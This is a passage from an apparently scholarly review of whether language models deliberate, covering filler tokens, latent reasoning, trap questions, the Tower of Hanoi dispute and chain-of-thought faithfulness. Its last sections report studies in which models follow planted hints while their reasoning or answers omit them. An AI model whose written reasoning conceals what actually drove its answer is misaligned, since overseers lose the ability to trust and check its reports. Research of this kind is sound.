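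In a second task, the model had to decode a list of items and count the pairs that added up to zero, but the key to the code came after the items. Positions in these models cannot attend to later ones, so the positions holding the items could not use the key. Repeating the encoded items after the key gave the model new positions that could attend to both, and accuracy reached 94 percent.

For these tasks, the model needed no written reasoning at inference. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which each step depended on the previous result. Pfau and colleagues observe that people usually write solutions of this second kind. Dots can therefore help when a model knows all the subproblems in advance, but they cannot replace written steps when it needs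 one result to choose the next step.

### Filler in ordinary language models

Developers can also train a model to use a special pause token. Sachin Goyal and colleagues (2023) inserted such tokens into the input to delay the answer. Results improved on several benchmarks when they included the pauses from the start of training, but were mixed when they added the pauses only in a final round.

Later experiments found gains without any such training. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added 16 to 8,192 spaces, tabs, line breaks, dashes, periods or padding tokens to questions for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. This filler helped most when placed just before the word "Answer:". The smallest model gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, while the largest gained only a little. Past about 1,024 tokens,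 accuracy on these questions nearly always fell to between 20 and 30 percent, roughly the rate expected from guessing among four options.

The authors conclude that the extra positions make up for a small model's lack of capacity. But the 12.4-point gain comes from the best of many combinations of model, filler and length, and the best filler differed between models and tests. So some of the improvement could come from a layout that happens to suit a model rather than from computation at the extra positions.

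Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the extra positions directly in two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither model had special training on filler or reinforcement learning for written reasoning. Questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" required an intermediate result.

| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
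|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| System of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped by similar amounts, but scrambled numbers or letters helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, as we should expect if the extra positions have to gather information from the question. The effect is not universal, since a third large model, Qwen 3, gained slightly on a spelling task but not on addition.

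The researchers translated the vectors at the dots into the tokens they most resembled. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first fact appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, the facts usually still appeared but the correct sum did not.

They also took the stored vectors at the dots from one question and put them into another, leaving the second question's text unchanged. The answer to the first question then rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates on questions with one fact. The model gave that answer outright in 13 percent of cases. So the contents of those vectors influence the answer, and the dots do more than improve the layout.

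These results complicate the comparison with a notepad, because a model can keep intermediate results at positions where the text contains only dots. When written reasoning improves an answer, part of the improvement may come from the extra positions rather than the content of the words. To measure the effect of the words, an experiment should therefore compare written reasoning with filler of the same length as well as with a direct answer.

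The same study also supports the theorists' distinction between room and sequence. Brauer and colleagues compared direct answers, dots and written steps on the systems of equations. When DeepSeek V3 answered directly, it worked out the intermediate values from lower to higher layers at a single position. With dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots looked like a single pass with more room, while the written steps looked like a series of computations. This comparison covers one model and one type of problem, and the examples in the input made the model write its steps in a fixed format.

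### Working in sequence without text

A model can also work step by step without writing anything. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. In a looped transformer, the top layer's output vectors go back through the same layers before the model produces a token. A model that always loops 30 layers four times is in effect a 120-layer model with repeated weights, so the limits on a single pass still apply. A looped model can avoid those limits only if the number of loops can grow with the problem.

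| Method | More positions | Longer sequence | Results in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No | No | No |
| Dots or pauses | Yes | No | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latent reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looped layers | No | Yes | No |

Latent reasoning can carry much more information from step to step than written reasoning. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold up to 64,000 bits, so the model could in principle keep several possibilities open instead of settling on one, as it must in a written step.

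Latent reasoning makes training slower. Existing text supplies every token in advance, so the network can process all positions at once during training. With latent reasoning, it must compute each vector before it can start on the next. This reflects the tradeoff that Merrill and Sabharwal describe, because a design that allows longer sequences of dependent steps gives up some of the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train.

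Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote in August 2026 that most modern language models use written intermediate reasoning. Brauer and colleagues review work on trained latent reasoning, including an experiment in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to store intermediate results in latent tokens on artificial tasks. Their own results show that hidden computation helps much larger models, but the dots provide only room for that computation. These results are not evidence that such models can carry out a long sequence of dependent steps without writing them out.

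If latent reasoning comes to match written reasoning, then the power of written reasoning comes from feeding results back into the model, whatever form they take. Words may still have a practical advantage. A model that writes "B E C D A" records one exact arrangement, and the next step starts from exactly that. A vector can carry a slightly wrong value forward, and small errors may build up over hundreds of steps.

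Whether a latent reasoner deliberates also depends on which account of human deliberation one accepts. It could meet Evans and Stanovich's definition, which doesn't require words, if its vectors served as working memory. It would not deliberate in Frankish's sense, which requires symbols such as words or numerals. A model that reasons in writing at least manipulates such symbols.

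## Whether models make intuitive errors and correct them by reasoning, as people do

A model that answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem when it responds directly, but 5 cents after written reasoning, seems to make the kind of mistake that led psychologists to distinguish two types of thinking. People and models might make it for the same reason, such as a habit of answering an easier question than the one asked. Or models may have learned the errors from text that people wrote, without sharing whatever causes them in people.

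### Trap questions in 2023

Hagendorff and colleagues ran the fullest early test. Models had probably seen Frederick's three original problems in training, so the researchers wrote 150 new ones, 50 modeled on each original. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but the intuitive wrong answer is 40 cents. The researchers also added 50 semantic illusions, questions with a hidden false premise, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills.

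They gave all 200 questions to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and four questions each to 500 people. They then excluded 45 people who admitted using a language model or some other outside help, which left 455. These are the results on the 150 reflection problems:

| | Correct | Lure | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
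| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Earlier and smaller models rarely gave the lure, the intuitive but wrong answer, and mostly gave answers that made no sense, such as "a lot". The lure made up less than 5 percent of answers from the smallest models, 21 percent from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and between 70 and 90 percent from the largest versions. A model apparently has to understand a question fairly well before it gives the lure, so this error is not simply a sign of incompetence.

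GPT-3 answered in a few words, while the ChatGPT models usually wrote out some reasoning first. To test whether the reasoning made the difference, Hagendorff and colleagues added the sentence "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to GPT-3's questions. The model then reasoned in writing every time. Its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent and its intuitive errors fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent. Reasoning therefore reduced intuitive errors more than it increased correct answers. Evans and Stanovich likewise accept that people can deliberate and still go wrong.

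The researchers also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 percent.

That small drop counts against the simple view that direct answers are System 1 and written reasoning is System 2. On that view, a model that cannot reason in writing should give the lure, as most people do. ChatGPT-4 did so only 10 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who could think for as long as they liked. ChatGPT-4 answering directly also did far better than GPT-3 reasoning in writing (88 percent against 28), so which model answered mattered much more than whether it reasoned in writing.

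A more careful dual-process account can accommodate the result. Practice can make intuition accurate, and De Neys found that many people who solve such problems were right at the first attempt. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly credit ChatGPT-4 with "well-developed intuition". On this account, however, a correct answer no longer shows that a model reasoned. The 7-point drop also shows a trace of the human pattern. When ChatGPT-4 could not write out its reasoning, lure answers rose by 10 points while other errors fell slightly.

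### Practice, shortcuts and copying

Hagendorff and colleagues improved GPT-3's direct answers by first showing it solved examples. On problems like the one about machines and widgets, accuracy rose from 2 to 92 percent after two examples. On lily-pad problems it rose from 12 to 92 percent after seven, and on bat-and-ball problems from 0 to about 78 percent after 30.

These differences match the difficulty of the shortcut available in each set of examples. The widget problems can be solved by copying a number from the question, the lily-pad problems by subtracting one from the total number of days, and the bat-and-ball problems by subtracting and then dividing by two. A model that had learned only to subtract one would do well on the 50 lily-pad problems but would fail if asked when the patch covered a quarter of the lake, which happens two days before the end. High accuracy on many versions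 of one puzzle can therefore come from a rule that works only for that puzzle.

In a separate preprint, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) used a different set of problems and changed the wording that prompts the intuitive wrong answer. In one problem, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. GPT-3 answered that the rice cooker costs $160, but the correct answer is $80. When the researchers removed the "more than" phrase from problems of this type, GPT-3 got all of them right. It also got 98 percent of the lily-pad type right when the researchers removed the mention of doubling, and 86 percent of the widget type when they broke up the series of matching numbers.

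GPT-3 seems to have subtracted 40 from 200 in both versions of the problem. This method is correct in the altered version, where the food processor simply costs $40, so the model probably did not understand the altered questions any better. Kahneman and Frederick explain the human error similarly, saying that people answer an easier question that the wording suggests.

GPT-3 cannot have copied the answer $160 from its training text, because the rice cooker problem was new. Hagendorff and Fabi conclude from such cases that copying human text only partly explains the errors. But new problems rule out only copied answers, and a model could also learn a habit from text. Schoolbooks contain many problems in which two things have a known total and the solution is to subtract, so subtraction is a likely continuation whenever a question starts that way.

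A habit of that kind is similar to the cause of the human error, since people presumably find subtraction tempting because they have done so much of it. But according to dual-process theory, people can also notice something wrong with the tempting answer and stop, and many who didn't could have. We can infer the temptation from GPT-3's lure answers, but not whether the model could have noticed the error and stopped.

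The explanation based on training text is stronger for the semantic illusions. GPT-3 accepted the false premise 72 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people. Hagendorff and colleagues counted these answers as lures only if the model also passed a follow-up question showing that it knew the relevant fact. After asking about the architect of the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, for instance, they asked which city the church is in (Barcelona). So GPT-3 had the knowledge and did not apply it. Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people seldom reply to a question by challenging it, so training text contains few examples of such replies. A model that had learned only what usually follows a question would therefore answer without challenging the false premise.

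Telling GPT-3 to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its accuracy on these questions from 18 to 54 percent. The instruction may have prompted something like reflection, but it also gave the model a hint about the kind of mistake the questions invite. ChatGPT-4 got 88 percent right without the instruction or any written reasoning.

### Newer models and the same traps

Very few models now fall for trap questions of this kind. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the 150 reflection problems to Jev, a commercial model that its makers describe as a general "System One". Given a situation and a list of options, Jev returns a probability for each option in a single call, without writing out any reasoning. It chose the right answer 99 percent of the time and the lure 1 percent.

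The comparison with people is loose, because Jev had four options to choose from and the people in the 2023 study had to come up with their own answers. Checking that 5 cents and $1.05 make $1.10 is easier than finding the 5 cents. Options don't make the problems easy for every model, though. GPT-3 chose the lure about 73 percent of the time in Hagendorff and Fabi's multiple-choice version.

Yang and colleagues also tested altered versions of the problems in which the trap was gone and the intuitive answer was correct. A model would tend to get these wrong if it had learned to avoid the obvious answer, or if it matched the problem to a famous puzzle and repeated that puzzle's solution. Jev got 96 percent of them right, so however it reaches its answers, they depend on what the question says.

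Jev did fail badly on another kind of problem, in which it had to work out something that the input left unstated. In one set of games, Jev and an opponent each choose an action, and a table shows what each pair of choices pays. In one game, two of Jev's three actions pay as follows:

| Jev's action | Opponent plays X | Opponent plays Y | Opponent plays Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 54 | 2 | 83 | 46.3 |
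| C | 86 | 85 | 62 | 77.7 |

The opponent's own payoffs are highest under Z whatever Jev does, so a rational opponent plays Z. Against Z, action B is the best choice (the third action pays only 12). Jev gave B a probability of only 0.13 and gave 0.79 to C, which looks best if one ignores what the opponent will do. Across all the games where the action with the highest average payoff was not the best choice, Jev was right 33 percent of the time, no better than chance. Instructing it to reason about the opponent hardly helped.

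Jev often had the information it needed. When Yang and colleagues asked it in a separate call to predict what the opponent would do, it was right 90 percent of the time. When they included its prediction in the input of a second call, accuracy in the misleading games rose from 33 to 94 percent.

This is close to Frankish's account of long division. Neither quick judgment is enough to solve the problem alone, but together they are enough once the written result of one is passed to the other. The error is also a more convincing counterpart to human intuition than errors on the old trap questions, because it persists even though the model can supply the missing fact when asked. But a program outside Jev requested the prediction and controlled where it was placed, so Jev supplied only the intuitions. Yang and colleagues also make no claim about how Jev works internally, and an ordinary language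 model might behave differently.

### Producing the human error on request

Models that no longer make an intuitive error themselves can still imitate it. Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, gave two four-question reflection tests to 473 adults and to simulated populations, in which a model plays hundreds of people with different traits. The description of each simulated person included a level of cognitive reflection. One question asks how much dirt there is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. The intuitive answer is 27 cubic feet, but the correct answer is none, because a hole contains no dirt.

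Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off, got full marks on both tests every time, even when playing an unreflective person. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave some lures (answers that are intuitive but wrong). On one test, Claude Sonnet 5's overall lure rate was almost identical to people's.

The simulated totals matched the human ones better than the individual scores did. On the other test, which the researchers had newly put together, 69 percent of real people scored between 1 and 3, catching some traps and missing others, compared with only 7 to 35 percent of the simulated people in these three populations. Between 49 and 82 percent of the simulated people got full marks, compared with 8 percent of real people, and most of the other simulated people scored 0 or 1. The models seem to have simulated unreflective people as consistently unreflective, whereas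 real people fall for some questions and not others.

In further runs on various models, how often a model gave the lure answer (the intuitive but wrong one) depended on the thinking setting, and in two models turning thinking off removed most of these answers. If they had come from haste, turning thinking off should have produced more of them. These models seem to have needed their written reasoning to work out what an unreflective person would say.

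The models were playing roles, so these results don't show how they answer otherwise. They do show that a model can give the intuitive wrong answer about as often as people do without making the mistake that leads people to it. Matching error rates are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. It would be better evidence if the same conditions made the errors more or less common in both people and models.

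### Belief bias and everyday judgment

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, is a useful test case because psychologists have studied what increases it in people. In *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that large models, like people, judged the logic of arguments more accurately when the content supported the right answer. But believable sentences are more common in text than unbelievable ones, so a model that has learned which sentences are probable might favour a believable conclusion for that reason alone.

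Time pressure and memory load make people rely more on belief, rather than just guess. The equivalent test for a model compares its direct answers with those it gives after written reasoning on the same arguments. The model shows the human pattern if its direct answers follow belief more and logic less, but not if they are only closer to chance. Dasgupta and colleagues tested models that predate reasoning models, so their results cannot show the effect of long written reasoning on the bias toward belief.

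Evidence on recent models is much broader for everyday judgments, such as who deserves blame for an accident or what someone wants. In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. They measured how closely each model's average answers followed people's, using the squared correlation R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match. The best model on text experiments reached 0.59, compared with 0.93 between one group of people and another.

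Larger models matched people more closely. So while models made fewer of the human mistakes on trap questions, they became more like people in ordinary judgment, though much more slowly than they improved at mathematics and coding. The remaining gap doesn't seem to be explained by models being better than people at the tasks. In the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, and the difference was not statistically significant.

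Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that models were copying published results by showing them the experimental materials and asking for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments. Its accuracy in recalling titles was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's, which is evidence against it reciting findings it had read. A model could still copy more loosely, by learning what people generally think about blame from the vast amount they have written about it.

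### Tasks that written reasoning helps or harms

If written reasoning works in models as deliberation does in people, it should help and harm performance on similar tasks. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning helped a great deal with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

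Most of the benefit of reasoning came from carrying out calculations and other symbolic operations, which dedicated programs did better still. This agrees with the theoretical results on step-by-step computation, but less well with the popular idea of System 2 as a general faculty of careful thought, which should also help with tricky questions about history or law. However, a person who doesn't know a historical date won't find it by thinking harder either.

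Written reasoning can make models do worse on some tasks where deliberation also hurts people. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on six tasks that psychologists had found people do worse on when they deliberate. Written reasoning clearly hurt the models' performance on three of them: learning the hidden grammar behind strings of letters, recognizing faces, and learning to classify objects when the rule has exceptions. On the grammar task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly, although the two models may differ in other ways. Results on the other three tasks were mixed.

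Models probably didn't copy their failure on the grammar task from text, since hardly anyone writes about misjudging strings of meaningless letters. A better explanation is that the grammar consists of many small regularities, which a quick overall impression can capture but a short verbal rule cannot. A person or model that reasons in words will rely on such a rule and do worse. People and models may well fail for the same reason here, but that reason is a limitation of words that would affect anything reasoning in them, and it doesn't require two separate systems.

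In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari and colleagues (2025) wrote a quick, intuitive answer and a slower, analytical answer to each of 2,000 questions, then trained some models to prefer the intuitive answers and others to prefer the analytical ones. The analytical models did better at arithmetic and symbolic problems, while the intuitive models did better on common sense. Blends of the two styles gave intermediate accuracy.

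The experiment shows that neither style is best for everything, which any dual-process theorist would accept. It can't show that models have the two styles naturally, because the researchers supplied both. The smooth change between the extremes looks more like the continuum that Kruglanski and Gigerenzer describe than like two kinds of process, though blending two different processes could also produce smooth averages.

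### Length of reasoning and human response time

Reasoning models write more on harder problems, much as people take longer over them. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar between Large Reasoning Models and Humans*, found that the number of tokens a model wrote before answering predicted how long people took on seven reasoning tasks. Within a task, models wrote more on the problems that took people longer. They also wrote more on the types of task that took people longer overall.

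Models' tendency to write more reasoning on harder problems could come partly from copying human text. Written solutions don't show how long the writer thought, but they tend to be longer for harder problems, and a model trained on them would learn the same pattern. Reinforcement learning could also produce this tendency, because it rewards whatever length of reasoning leads to correct answers, and problems with more steps need longer reasoning.

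The correlation between the tokens models write and the seconds people take could also arise simply because some problems require more steps. A person takes longer to add two long numbers than two short ones, and so does a simple program that works digit by digit. Trap questions would provide a more specific test, because they tend to slow people down even when people give the lure, and the number of steps doesn't explain that delay. If models also wrote more on those questions while still giving the lure, the resemblance would extend to the conflict between answers that De Neys describes.

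### The "illusion of thinking" dispute

The relation between difficulty and length appeared not to hold in the best-known experiment on reasoning models. In the Apple paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

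"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without long written reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning gave a clear advantage. On hard ones, accuracy fell to zero either way. The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles became harder, but began to write less near the difficulty at which their accuracy reached zero, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt did not help, so the models had trouble even carrying out steps they had been given.

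Lawsen (2025) raised several objections to the design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing. One objection is plainly correct. Shojaee and colleagues had counted failures on unsolvable versions of the River Crossing puzzle against the models. In this puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without anyone being left with the wrong companion, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those versions and replied that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

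Lawsen also argued that long solutions ran into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes 40,950 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes 81,910, which is more than the 64,000 available. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the models were already failing at around eight, where the solution takes only 2,550 tokens. Lawsen replies that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and he cites one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but it does not explain why, with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move at around the fortieth move.

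Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result suggests that the models knew the method even if they could not carry it out reliably, a "knowing-doing gap" that people also have.

Small slips could in fact produce something that looks like a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole solution with probability

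P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With p = 0.99, the chance of completing the puzzle without an error is 73 percent for five disks, 28 percent for seven, 8 percent for eight and almost nothing for ten, even though the model is equally accurate on each move. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea by removing the randomness from DeepSeek R1's choice of tokens, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but a network can also make mistakes without randomness. A 1 percent error rate per move would not explain failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, which the model should complete 90 percent of the time.

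Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side was partly right. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks.

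*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) offers a dual-process hypothesis for the drop in written reasoning, comparing it to a person giving up on a task that is too hard. It cites a 1966 experiment by Kahneman and Jackson Beatty in which people's pupils widened, a sign of effort, as they tried to remember more digits. In the paper's account, the pupils narrowed again beyond six or seven digits, when the task exceeded people's capacity. Reasoning models likewise wrote the most at about seven or eight disks and less with more disks. On this reading, the models were withdrawing System 2 from a problem that wasn't worth the effort.

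The two curves have a similar shape, but the similar numbers mean little because eight disks require 255 moves, while eight digits are only eight items. The paper also predicts that "rest" periods might restore a model's performance, as they do for a tired person. But a transformer doesn't get tired, since its weights are the same after a long answer as before it. Starting again with a shorter text might help, but only because the input would be different.

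Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns trying to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The copies kept using large numbers of tokens even when they were failing, often moving the same disks back and forth. This counts against the idea of withdrawal, since a model that cut its effort whenever a puzzle was beyond it should have done so there too. The drop may therefore depend on how researchers set the task.

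The limit on reasoning may also be specific to particular models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan in a block-stacking puzzle, a type Shojaee and colleagues also used. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how many steps of a simple task models can execute in one turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while models without written reasoning struggled to complete more than a few. Memory for digits varies much less than this between human adults, so an eighteenfold difference between two models probably has more to do with how developers built and trained them than with a general limit on reasoning.

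## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Written reasoning raises models' scores on many tasks, but that does not show that it produced any particular answer. It counts as deliberation only if the answer depends on it. Suppose a model writes three lines of algebra for the bat-and-ball problem and then gives 5 cents as the price of the ball. If the network had already computed that answer before it wrote the first line, the algebra is only a justification added afterward. People in a 1976 study by Evans and Wason similarly gave confident justifications for a solution they had been handed.

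### Influence, faithfulness and prior commitment

Researchers ask three questions about written reasoning, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another:

- Does the text influence the answer, so that a different text would have led to a different answer?
- Is the text faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that in fact determined the answer?
- Had the network already settled on the answer before it wrote the text?

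Written reasoning can influence an answer without being faithful, like the misleading notes of the Catalan-number program, or be faithful without influencing the answer, as when a model that has memorized a date writes "I remember this date" before giving it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where a model's initial belief was weak, while reasoning that didn't change the answer occurred mostly where the belief was strong.

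### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The most direct way to test whether the written reasoning influences the answer is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging about four sentences each. They then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the text, or replaced all of it with dots.

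In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four. The model multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. Its answer changed with the written reasoning, even though the question still contained the correct number.

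The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. How often it changed answers had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent, yet it influenced answers more than on any other task except algebra. Presumably it turned some wrong answers into right ones and nearly as many right answers into wrong ones.

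Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against the idea that the exact wording carried hidden information useful to this model. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy, as in other early tests of filler text. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, which may be because more capable models can more often answer without the written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions how widely this finding applies, since Lanham and colleagues tested only one family of models.

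Training matters as well as size. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning on questions about common sense, analysis and science. Distilled models, which learn by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, changed their first answer 65 percent of the time. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did so 24 percent of the time, about as often as ordinary chat models (25 percent), but their changes were more often corrections. This resembles the two-response experiments on people, in which those who ended up right had often been right at the start.

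An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning was idle, because checking a sum and finding it correct is also reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the model's confidence in its final answer a after each step of the reasoning:

cᵢ = p_θ(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ)

If the written reasoning doesn't produce the answer, the model's confidence should stay roughly level as it reasons. In the chat models it mostly did, except on hard science questions. In the distilled models it rose, often sharply at the last step. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, showed marked shifts in confidence even when its first and final answers were the same.

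### Replacing one sentence at a time

If the decisive sentence usually comes late, cutting the reasoning short will make every earlier sentence look useless, including the one that led the model to write it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid this by letting the model finish. They delete a sentence S and everything after it, have the model continue 100 times from that point, and record the final answers. They then do the same with S left in place and compare the two sets of answers. Of the continuations without S, they count only those in which the model replaced S with a sentence of different meaning.

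Let p(a) be the share of runs without S that end in answer a, and q(a) the share with S. The measure of S's importance is

D = Σ p(a) log₂ [p(a) / q(a)]

Suppose 40 percent of runs reach the right answer without S and 80 percent reach it with S, and all other runs give the same wrong answer. Then D = 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.55 bits. If the percentages are the same with and without S, D is 0.

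The researchers applied this to a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. For each of ten hard mathematics problems, they used one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning, averaging 144 sentences. The most important sentences were those that made a plan, expressed doubt or changed course. When the researchers instead interrupted the model and forced it to answer, calculations seemed to matter most. Both results make sense, because a calculation supplies a number, but an earlier sentence has often determined which calculation the model will do.

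In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first pursued the answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the start of the full binary number does not count. A sentence proposing to check the first digit could change the answer, while the arithmetic that follows from it would be routine.

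On Frankish's account, deliberation requires some steps to direct the others in this way. Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads (the units that make up attention in each layer) that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Disabling these heads hurt accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads, and the distilled model seemed to concentrate its attention more than the model it was built from. This is some evidence that training can give certain components a special role in long reasoning.

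However, the choice of problems and model made it easy to find that the written reasoning influenced the answer. The researchers picked problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, so its answer was not yet settled when it began to write. The model was also distilled, and according to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, distilled models are the kind whose answers depend most on their reasoning.

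### Planted hints

To test whether reasoning is faithful, researchers need to know what determined the answer, so they usually add something to the prompt that is likely to influence it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but didn't appear in their reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues used the method on reasoning models. In a typical version, the model gets the same question with and without the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If adding the sentence switches the model's answer to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

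Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 open reasoning models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8 percent of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer text acknowledged the hint. Often only the reasoning did, as in 62.7 percent of cases with hints that were unethical to use. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both places 58.8 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an extreme case in GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its reasoning and none of its answers, though these figures come from keyword matching and are only a rough guide.

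Whether a model leaves something out of its answer text has little bearing on whether it deliberated. A judge who weighs an expert's opinion but leaves it out of her written judgment has still deliberated, though she has not been candid. Omissions from the reasoning matter more, and they are far more common in some models than in those Young tested. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested three chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint at least 80 percent of the time.

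Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of this reasoning is incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text could describe everything a network computes. If so, a model that tries the same question again should sometimes mention the hint. With the professor's hint, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in close to 90 percent of cases, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. When formatting conveyed the hint, extra attempts hardly raised the share of cases in which a model mentioned it.

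The 90 percent is less impressive than it looks. If each attempt has probability m of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − m)¹⁶, which reaches 0.9 when m is only about 0.13. At that rate, the hint is missing from about seven of every eight attempts, which brevity alone does not explain.

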